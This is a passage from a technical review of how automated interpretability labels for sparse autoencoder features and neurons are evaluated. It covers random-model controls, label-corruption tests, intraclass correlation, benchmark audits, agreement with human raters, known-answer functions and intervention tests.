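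Whether this means the metric is faulty depends on what the score is for. The label "vegetables" is correct, because that feature of the random model is active on that word. A random network still receives the same vector each time a word appears, so an SAE can find features for individual words before the model has learned anything. The noise version removes this regularity, and its scores fell to chance. The score therefore reflected real structure, most of it in the text. Random networks may also add structure of their own. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in experiments with toy data, but left open how much it contributes.

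A high average score does not show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. The evidence for that is how far the trained model's score exceeds the random model's, and here the two were almost the same. The similar scores do not mean that training adds nothing. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues also tried a version of their small model with random weights. They found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others, and concluded that training had created a richer structure. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs miss what trained models learn, only that average scores do not show whether SAEs capture it.

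Some of the printed scores are harder to explain. One feature of a random model is active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". Its label describes polite expressions of gratitude, yet that label scored 0.946. The printed passages may be unrepresentative of the feature, or the test items may have contained clues to the answer. Shuffling the labels would show whether the score depended on this label.

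Comparing average scores between models is also complicated, because each feature gets its own newly written label and a difference could come from the features or from the labels. Paulo and Belrose (2026) address this in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* by scoring features without labels.

### Randomising the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. Training normally adjusts both. If high scores show that an SAE has found the model's real features, an SAE with random parts should score much worse.

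Researchers trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 random features from each SAE, then used each label to classify 100 passages. The feature was active on half of these passages, and the other half were chosen at random from those where it was inactive. The average accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.87 for one whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

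Two things weaken this result. First, "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, or an angle of up to 37 degrees. That is very close in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but training could still determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length. Second, and more importantly, training could change the encoder freely. A label test checks only when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder and not on the feature's direction, so a decoder with nearly random directions is only an indirect control for label scores.

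A random encoder is a more direct control, and it did lower the scores, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. The metric can therefore detect random activity patterns, at least on average. But since some of these features still score that high, a few well-labelled examples are poor evidence that an SAE works.

Korznikov and colleagues found similarly small gaps on other measures. One tests how well a classifier can recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single feature. Ordinary SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.72 and the best randomised version reached 0.69. Another tests whether editing features can change one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 and the best randomised version scored 0.73. However, the best randomised scores come from different versions, and no single version matched the ordinary SAE on everything.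 The version that did best on editing scored only 0.66 on recognising concepts.

The ordinary SAEs also reconstructed activations better in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues tested for statistical significance, and were significantly better at recognising concepts in 21 of 30. The researchers ran the label scoring only once, so it is unclear whether the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is real.

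In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. They say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves, and suggest that there would be better evidence for a new design if it clearly beat the randomised versions.

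### Corrupting the label

Another control is to damage a correct label and check whether the score falls. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses this approach to compare 18 metrics for scoring labels. In the paper's example, a neuron is active on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. The table gives each label's recall (the share of active images that the label covers), precision (the share of covered images that are active) and intersection over union (IoU, the number of images that are both active and covered divided by the number that are active, covered or both).

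| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU scores "pet" higher than every other label. Recall is just as high for "animal" as for "pet", and precision is just as high for "dog" and "cat".

The two general tests start from a list of the inputs that fit the correct label. The *missing labels test* randomly removes about half of them, imitating a label that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds inputs that don't fit, imitating a label that is too broad. A good metric's score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

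Recall failed, although Oikarinen and colleagues describe a version of it as perhaps the most common way to evaluate neuron labels. In that version, researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. Nobody checks the label against other inputs, so for a neuron that responds only to pets, "animal" would score as well as "pet".

Mean activation difference also failed. It is the average activation on inputs that fit the label minus the average on inputs that do not. Moving a random half of the fitting inputs to the other group leaves the first average about the same and, if those inputs are rare, barely raises the second.

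AUC, the ranking probability that Heap and colleagues reported, also failed. Suppose that 100 passages out of 100,000 activate a feature, and a label fits exactly those 100. If the label is broadened to fit 100 inactive passages too, half of its matches are wrong, and F1 drops from 1 to 0.67. But the label still fits every active passage and only 0.1% of the inactive ones, so AUC and balanced accuracy both stay above 0.999.

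The choice of test inputs can also make a good metric fail. Correlation passed when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it on all the inputs, but failed when they used only the top-activating inputs and a random sample of others, as Bills and colleagues had done. A random sample seldom includes the inputs that would show that a label is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric. The damage in their tests is random, whereas a real label that is too narrow may miss one whole kind of input, such as cats.

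These failures also affect the comparisons with random models and SAEs. Heap and colleagues used AUC, and Korznikov and colleagues used accuracy on equal numbers of active and random inactive passages, so neither test would penalise broad labels much. A stricter test might give the trained and random versions different scores, but the trained versions would not necessarily score higher. For example, a stricter test would not penalise the label "vegetables" for a feature that is active only on that word, because the label is neither too broad nor too narrow.

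## Checking that a score repeats

Even a score that depends on both the label and the trained model can change when someone recomputes it, because every run involves arbitrary choices, such as which passages the explainer and scorer see. If equally reasonable choices would have given a feature 0.6 instead of 0.9, the 0.9 is weak evidence about that feature.

### The intraclass correlation

To measure how well scores repeat, researchers score the same features several times and split the variance of the scores into two parts. Variance between features comes from lasting differences, with some features scoring higher than others in run after run. Variance within features comes from changes in a single feature's score between runs. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share that lies between features:

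ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good. If the variance is 0.01 between features and 0.03 within them, the ICC is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. If researchers apply the same test to a more varied set of features, with a between-feature variance of 0.09, the ICC is 0.09/0.12 = 0.75, although each feature's score varies as much as before. The features' scores are further apart, so the noise changes their order less often.

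A low ICC can therefore mean that the test is noisy or that the features differ little. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that for brain scans, too, researchers can raise the ICC by reducing measurement error or by choosing participants who differ more in age.

### Changing one step of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues measured ICCs for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity on two models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They scored the same features repeatedly while changing one step of the pipeline:

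- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub)
- the random draw (five draws of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. Each cell of the table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
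|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect on simulation and detection scores, but changing the passages had a large effect. For example, the printed label for a Pythia feature that responds to algebra was identical in three of the five draws, but its simulation scores in those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The test passages are the most likely cause, and comparing the labels would not have revealed this variation.

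A ratio of variances cannot be negative, but its estimate can be, because the formula estimates the between-feature variance by subtraction. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative values for simulation as rankings less consistent than chance. Another possible explanation is that they used the one-way ICC for the draws, which counts any change in a feature's score as noise, even a change that all the features share. For example, if three features score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in one draw and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the next, their order and spacing are identical, but the one-way ICC is −0.38. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this version misleading when all the scores in a condition shift together. They recommend reporting two others, one that counts the shift as error and one that ignores it.

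Simulation scores did shift in this way. The average over all the Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, and the same two draws gave the highest and lowest averages on Apertus. But the shift explains only part of the problem, because a rough correction for it, using the published means and standard deviations, raises the simulation ICC to only about 0.1 on Pythia, and less on Apertus.

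The rankings were also unstable, which a shift shared by all the scores cannot explain. The lists of the ten highest-scoring features from two draws had, on average, fewer than one feature in common for simulation and detection, and two or three for fuzzing. Two lists of ten chosen at random from the roughly 240 Pythia features would have an average of 0.4 in common. When only the wording of the label changed, the two top-ten lists for detection had about nine features in common.

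Some of the ICCs are probably low because the features' scores differed so little. Each detection test had ten active and ten inactive passages, so changing one of the scorer's answers moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation across features within each draw was also about 0.05. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, which left little real difference between features to detect. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every condition, but this may not apply to other versions of the test, since fuzzing scores were much higher in Heap and colleagues' examples.

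Scores may vary between corpora because a feature can respond to different things in different kinds of text, rather than because of noise. One Pythia feature received a label about infectious bacteria on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub code. Both labels could be right. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that such specialisation cannot explain all of the variation, because scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which they class as general web text. However, the Pile also contains code and academic papers, so specialisation could still contribute to that instability. Scoring the features on two random samples of the same corpus would separate noise from specialisation more clearly.

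They also compared three SAE architectures and divided the variation in scores among architecture and the four pipeline choices. Architecture accounted for 3% or less of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of model and metric. The exception was detection on Apertus, where the paper gives 11% in its text and 15% in a table. The random draw accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores and more than 60% in purity scores.

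These percentages depend on how much each choice varied. Switching from web text to computer code is a large change, while the three designs may be about equally good. Even so, the figures show how easily a comparison can go wrong. On Pythia, one design had an average simulation score of 0.76 and another had 0.60, but the average for a single SAE changed by four times that difference between draws.

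### Auditing a benchmark

Papers that propose new SAE designs usually compare averages over many features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked how well such averages repeat for six tests in SAEBench, a standard suite for comparing SAEs. One is an automated-interpretation score, which resembles detection and averages over 1,000 random features. Chanin ran this test five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs.

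This gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that one run of each can reliably detect. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% threshold is 2.78 standard deviations instead of the usual 1.96:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

If two SAEs score 0.84 and 0.85, the test has not shown that either is better. Averaging five runs of each would lower the threshold, calculated the same way, to about 0.006.

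The threshold covers only the noise from rerunning the test. Retraining an SAE from a different random seed also changes its score. To measure this, Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and scored them at nine points during training. Differences between the variants made up 16% of the variance in the automated-interpretation score, compared with 11% for the training seed and 72% for fluctuations during training. In simulations of pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 10% about one time in 50, so this is weak evidence that the score can distinguish between the variants. The best-scoring variant was not the same for all three seeds.

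The score did somewhat better on four SAEs that differed more. It rose during training for all four, as a measure of quality should. But its spread across the SAEs was only 1.8 times its fluctuation between checkpoints, compared with 14 times for reconstruction error.

Two other tests failed the audit. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features that matter most to a classifier for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms that classifier more than classifiers for other categories. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that learned a coincidence in its training data, such as all doctors being male. It then measures how much removing gender-related features corrects the bias. When these tests removed 500 features, scores fell over the course of training, as if training made the SAEs worse. At the usual setting of ten features, the spurious-correlation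 score still fell for two of the four SAEs. The perturbation score rose, but its standard deviation across reruns was 39% of its average.

Chanin also tested whether scores track SAE quality, using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Across 35 SAEs trained on this data, the perturbation score at the ten-feature setting had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE matched the true features. The spurious-correlation score had a correlation of 0.65, but a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 features removed, the correlation for this score was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

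This check could not cover automated interpretation, because the artificial activations don't come from text and an explainer would have nothing to read. The audit therefore shows how well the automated-interpretation score repeats, but not whether a higher score means a better SAE. Even a rule that ignores the label can give the same result every time. Chanin also ran a cruder check on a real SAE. Shuffling the features' directions left the score at 0.79, as expected, because the test checks only when features are active. Replacing the SAE's weights with random ones lowered the score to 0.69.

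### Steady averages and unsteady features

Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004 doesn't contradict the low ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues found, because Chanin measured the average over 1,000 features, while an ICC describes how well a test separates individual features. In van der Ben and colleagues' detection results, the average for Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the ICC was only 0.18.

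Average scores vary less between runs than individual scores because the individual errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, averaging over 1,000 features divides their standard deviation by √1000, or about 32. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 features in every run, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a single feature. A feature that scores 0.80 and one that scores 0.90 could plausibly swap places in the next run.

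Psychologists call a similar pattern the reliability paradox (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017, *The reliability paradox*). In the Stroop task, people take longer to name the colour of blue ink when it spells the word "red". *Reliability and statistical power* notes that this effect shows up even in small samples, but that a person's score often differs from one session to the next. People vary little in how much the word slows them down. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that this makes the average effect easy to detect but individual differences hard to measure.

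Average scores can therefore be used to compare SAEs if they cover enough features. If errors are independent, Chanin's threshold of 0.016 for 1,000 features rises to about 0.036 for 200. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between ordinary and partly randomised SAEs, using 200 features from each, so the gap could be due to chance if their test was about as noisy as Chanin's.

Small samples can also hide real differences. *C²R* (2026) proposes a change to SAE training and reports, from a sample of 128 features per SAE, that it does not significantly affect interpretability. With similar noise, the comparison could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.045. When the researchers replaced the scorer, GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. The choice between these scorers evidently mattered little, but this doesn't show how much the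 averages would change with a new sample of features.

Averaging over more features does not remove an error that they all share. The average simulation score on Pythia changed by 0.65 between draws, even though each average covered more than 200 features. Scoring two SAEs with the same corpus, settings and scorer should cancel some of these shared errors, but comparing averages from different papers does not.

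Choosing individual features to study is harder. With an ICC of 0.25, a feature that scores 0.20 above the average in one run will typically be only 0.05 above it in the next. Many of the ten highest-scoring features out of several hundred will be there mostly by chance.

Repeating the test makes scores more reliable. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* found that people's scores also become more reliable with more trials. In the worked example, averaging nine runs would cut the within-feature variance from 0.03 to 0.0033 and raise the ICC from 0.25 to 0.75. Given the detection ICCs for random draws, reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws on Pythia and 39 on Apertus. Doing this for millions of features would take a lot of compute, but a researcher could score every feature once and repeat the test only for a shortlist.

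## Checking labels against people, known answers and interventions

A score can be the same on every run and still be wrong, so researchers have compared labels and scores with people's judgements, test cases with known answers, and the effects of changing a model's activations. These comparisons test different claims about a label, so a label can pass one and fail another.

### Agreement, kappa and correlation

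Researchers can check a language model scorer by giving it and people the same texts and calculating the percentage of answers that match. This percentage is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high because most texts don't activate most features.

Suppose two raters judge which of 100 texts activate a feature. The first marks five texts as active, the second marks four, and three texts are on both lists.

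| | Second rater: active | Second rater: inactive |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: active | 3 | 2 |
| First rater: inactive | 1 | 94 |

They agree on 97 texts. But someone who marked every text inactive without reading it would agree with the first rater on 95. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them answers "active":

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

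Here the chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.04 for "active" plus 0.95 × 0.96 for "inactive", or 0.914. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.914)/(1 − 0.914), or about 0.65. Kappa is 0 for the rater who marks everything inactive.

When raters give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers usually report a correlation, which ignores whether one rater scores consistently higher than another. If a person scores three labels 2, 3 and 4 and a model scores them 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1 even though the two never give the same score. Like the ICC, the correlation also falls when the items differ little from one another.

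*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both an agreement rate of 97.3% and a correlation of 0.74 as evidence that GPT-5-mini can replace people as a scorer. For each of 30 features, three annotators each studied the texts that activated it, wrote a label, and used the label to predict which of 15 new texts would activate it. Each annotator made 450 predictions and disagreed with GPT-5-mini on 10 to 15 of them.

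The paper gives neither kappa nor the share of texts marked active, so the 97.3% agreement is hard to interpret. If the annotators and GPT-5-mini each marked 5% of the texts, kappa would be about 0.72. But in the printed example, a feature for round and circular shapes, five or six of the 15 texts seem to fit. If a third is typical, kappa would be about 0.94, and the agreement would be as strong as the 97.3% suggests.

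The correlation of 0.74 compares the features' scores, not the individual answers. A score is the share of 15 predictions that were right, so one answer changes it by about 0.07. Most features score near the maximum, averaging around 0.92 for most of the SAEs in the paper, so a few disagreements can change their order. The correlation was 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the three annotators. With only 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.87. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-5-mini and people make similar predictions, but weaker evidence that they would rank features in the same order.

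The study also did not test whether people could use the labels a language model had written, because the annotators worked from their own labels and never saw the model's. If the model's labels contained wording that only another language model could use, the study would not have revealed it.

### Experts predicting activations

A more direct test gives people the labels and compares their predictions with the real activations. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) did this for a medical search system in *Explanations that Transfer*. They trained an SAE on the vectors that the system uses to match questions with passages, and used a small medical language model to label its features. Five clinicians who work with the researchers' company, Doctolib, then read the labels of 30 features and judged 30 passages on a scale from 1 (the feature is definitely inactive) to 4 (definitely active).

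The feature was active on half of the 30 passages. The clinicians' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with whether it was active, and gave the right answer for 27 passages. On the other three, the feature was active but the clinicians missed it.

The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result describes how well clinicians can use the best labels. The automated scorer's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.44 with activations from the same collection of texts, but that average covers a much wider set of features, so it doesn't show that clinicians are better at the task than the scorer. Averaging five people's answers cancels some of their errors, so a single clinician would probably do worse than the panel. With 30 passages, an accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%.

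The study also cannot validate the automated score, because it selected only top-scoring features. To find out whether people predict better with high-scoring labels, researchers must include some low-scoring ones. Bouchacourt and Brison could have drawn ten features from each third of the score range without taking any more of the clinicians' time.

### Agreement about ratings

In some studies, people rate explanations instead of making predictions. *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova et al., 2026) tested whether a language model can replace such raters. The explanations were for models that use tables of data to predict outcomes such as whether a customer will cancel a phone contract. GPT-5.4 rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how well the explanation would help someone take the right next step). Forty-eight people recruited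 online rated a few of the same explanations. The rank correlation between their average ratings and GPT-5.4's was 0.693.

This figure rests on 32 pairs of averages, from four explanations and eight qualities. Pooling the qualities can produce a high correlation even if the model cannot tell which explanation people prefer. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also find explanations clearer than they are actionable, that alone will push the correlation up. Here is an invented example with two explanations:

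| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A, clarity | 6 | 5 |
| Explanation B, clarity | 5 | 6 |
| Explanation A, actionability | 3 | 2 |
| Explanation B, actionability | 2 | 3 |

The rank correlation over all four rows is 0.6, although people prefer A on both qualities and the model prefers B.

When Fleischhauer and colleagues calculated the correlation for each quality separately, it ranged from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability. Each value comes from only four explanations, and two random orderings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. The researchers call these figures exploratory. It would take many more explanations to find out whether GPT-5.4 can pick the explanation people would prefer.

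Even perfect agreement on ratings would not show that an explanation is useful, because nobody in the study used one to do anything. The actionability rating comes closest, but it is only a guess about whether the explanation would help. Agreement about faithfulness also does not show that an explanation is faithful, because raters who find the same explanation convincing will agree whether or not it is true. People and GPT-5.4 ranked the four explanations similarly for faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.8. But on a larger set of explanations, GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated (−0.13) to a test that removes the inputs an explanation ranks as most important and measures how much the model's output changes. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking.

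Human ratings also don't necessarily agree with other automatic measures. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) found only a few studies that had compared the two, and all of them reported weak correlations. Only experiments in which people perform a task can show whether either measure predicts how well they perform it.

### Functions with known workings

Nobody has a set of known correct explanations for the features of a real model, so some researchers build test cases that they already know how to explain. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions, including arithmetic formulas, operations on strings of letters, and imitation neurons. Unlike Chanin's artificial activations, the imitation neurons respond to text, so an explainer can label them.

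Schwettmann and colleagues made imitation neurons by having a language model, Vicuna, judge whether a word was associated with a concept such as plants and botany. A neuron's activation was Vicuna's probability of answering yes. The average activation was 0.85 for words that people had associated with the right concept and 0.08 for words associated with other concepts, so the neurons mostly worked as designed. Some responded to either of two unrelated concepts, as many real neurons do. Other functions had exceptions, such as one that returned a country's capital unless the country was in Asia.

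In FIND, the method under test chooses inputs, sees the outputs and writes a description of the function. For arithmetic and string functions it also writes code, which the researchers run on test inputs and compare with the real function. To score a description in words, another language model reads it and picks which of three input-output pairs came from the function. For the function that names capitals, the pairs might be Germany and Berlin, Germany and Europe, and ruby and red. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and a vague description such as "turns a country into a city" would be enough to pick the right pair. An incomplete description would also pass unless the test pair was an exception, so FIND also requires methods to identify the exceptions directly.

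The best method, an agent that designed its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture a function's general behaviour but miss local details. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

When the correct answer is known, a wrong description is clearly the explainer's error, whereas a wrong description of a real feature may be due to the feature itself being incoherent. The answers in FIND are known because each imitation neuron is built around one or two concepts that fit in a few words, but some real features may have no accurate short description. A method that fails on FIND is therefore unlikely to work on a real model, but a method that passes still has to be tested on one.

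### Expert explanations as the answer key

Published research on real models could also serve as an answer key. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues collected six analyses of circuits, the groups of components a model uses for a particular task, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Most of these components are attention heads, which move information between tokens. In one task, indirect object identification, a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on each component and described its role. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the roles the original researchers had reported.

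The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments did about as well. Either the agent's experiments added little, or comparing final answers could not show what they added. Random guessing would also succeed more often on some tasks than others, because one task had only two roles to choose from and another had seven.

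Haklay and colleagues found that some of the experts' answers were questionable. One paper had described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent did not consistently find this pattern. In 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The original description may still be right for the sentences used in that paper, but using it as the answer key would mean marking a more accurate description wrong.

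The agent may also have known some of the answers already. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering this circuit. Yet Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, its descriptions rarely used the original paper's terms, and it did not get every role right. An imperfect score therefore does not rule out memorisation.

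Claude could often guess the published answer for tasks it did not seem to remember. For example, given only a task that asks which object is in which box, it proposed an algorithm much like the published one. Few circuits have published analyses and most involve simple behaviours, so there are few plausible answers.

To test how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on the indirect object task hardly changed until shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mix, then dropped sharply. If Claude had relied on memory alone, accuracy would not have dropped. But accuracy could have held steady before the drop either because Claude remembered the answers or because it found the real pattern despite the noise.

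Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured this change for every pair of heads, then calculated whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. The resulting silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. On the five tasks tested, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. Groupings that scored higher generally matched the experts' groupings better, but on one task there was almost no relationship. The measure also covers only the grouping, so describing the groups wrongly would not lower an agent's score.

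### Changing the activations

A label such as "years" describes what a neuron responds to, but a reader may also take it to mean that the model uses the neuron to work with years. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested this second claim by intervening on the model. It also found that Bills and colleagues' GPT-4 labels had low precision and recall.

Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and researchers want to test whether a particular neuron carries the year in the prompt. They run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and insert that value while the model processes the prompt about 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task.

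The paper applied the test to about 80,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 had given labels about numbers, verbs, times or places. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. For each concept, the researchers ranked the neurons by how well their labels matched it, replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons, and counted how often the output changed as expected. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did about as well as random neurons. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than ranking neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test inputs.

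That last comparison shows that changing the right neurons could affect the model's behaviour, and that the labels were poor at picking those neurons out. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for about 80% of the effect. Without this comparison, the test might have seemed too hard for any label to pass, because the researchers never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

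Ranking neurons by their activations worked well there, but it is not reliable in general. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) studies the scores researchers use to find the SAE features behind a behaviour. These scores measure how closely a feature's activation follows the behaviour across ordinary prompts. Researchers then often switch off or strengthen the highest-scoring features and expect the behaviour to change.

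This can fail when two features always have the same activation but the model's output depends only on the second. The first feature then predicts the output perfectly, although changing it has no effect. Guo and colleagues proved a general version. On ordinary prompts, we can observe only how the output responds to the variation in those prompts, and an intervention usually moves the activations in some other direction. When it does, those observations alone cannot determine even whether the effect will be positive or negative. The same reasoning applies to autointerpretability scores, which also use only activations on ordinary text.

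Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.35 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that one discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability, but switching off the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.40. They chose the example after their main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

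Someone with access to the model's weights can estimate the effect of an intervention from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes:

predicted effect = average over prompts of (change in activation × gradient)

Multiplying the gradient by the change in an activation gives a predicted change in the output. If an intervention lowers an activation by 2 and the gradient is 0.1, the predicted change is −0.2. Across four models, this method correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear fit between activations and outputs were right in only 17% to 35%. Part of this gap arises because the linear fit used only the final token. It predicted no effect for features that were inactive there, and these cases counted as wrong.

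The gradient is accurate only for changes that are not too large. When Guo and colleagues strengthened features by their maximum observed activation, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all of them. At five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Researchers can therefore use gradients to shortlist features, but should then run the intervention at the strength they plan to use.

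### When the standards disagree

Averaging the results of these comparisons into one grade would hide what has gone wrong. Suppose people can use the label "years" to predict when a feature is active, but changing the feature never affects the years a model writes. The label is then good enough for finding texts that mention years, but no use for stopping the model from mentioning them. For that second purpose, the result of the intervention matters much more than people's predictions.

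When two tests of the same claim give different results, researchers can usually check the model to find out which is right. If an agent's description of a head contradicts a published one, they can measure where the head attends, as Haklay and colleagues did, before counting the agent's answer as wrong. If people and a scorer disagree about whether a text activates a feature, researchers can check the recorded activation. Sometimes people and the scorer disagree because the label is ambiguous. For example, GPT-4's label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Rewording the label and repeating the test would show whether the ambiguity caused the disagreement.

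When a label fails every test, either the label or the feature could be at fault. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers tell which. A person reads the texts that activate the feature and looks for a pattern before judging the label. If the texts are "freind", "adress" and "recieve" and the label describes their topic, the explainer has missed the misspellings and a new label may fix the problem. If the texts have nothing in common, no label will work. Two features can also divide a concept arbitrarily, for example if each responds to some mathematical terms and not others. Each may look fine alone, so the person has to compare them.

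DECODE shows labels from three explainers and scores from three metrics for each feature, and treats agreement among them as a sign that a label is reliable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share a bias, so the tool also uses the metrics and leaves the judgement to a person. For example, if all three language models overlook a spelling pattern, their labels will match, and a person has to read the texts to notice what they missed.

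## Testing whether explanations help people predict a model

An accurate explanation may still not help people predict what the model will do. Researchers test whether it helps with forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output for a new input, and counterfactual simulation, in which they predict its output for an edited input.

### Forward and counterfactual tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early controlled test with two classifiers. One judged whether excerpts from movie reviews were positive, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward simulation test had four phases:

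1. The participant studies 16 inputs with the correct label and the model's prediction, but no explanations.
2. The participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant returns to the original 16 inputs, which now come with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The uplift is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

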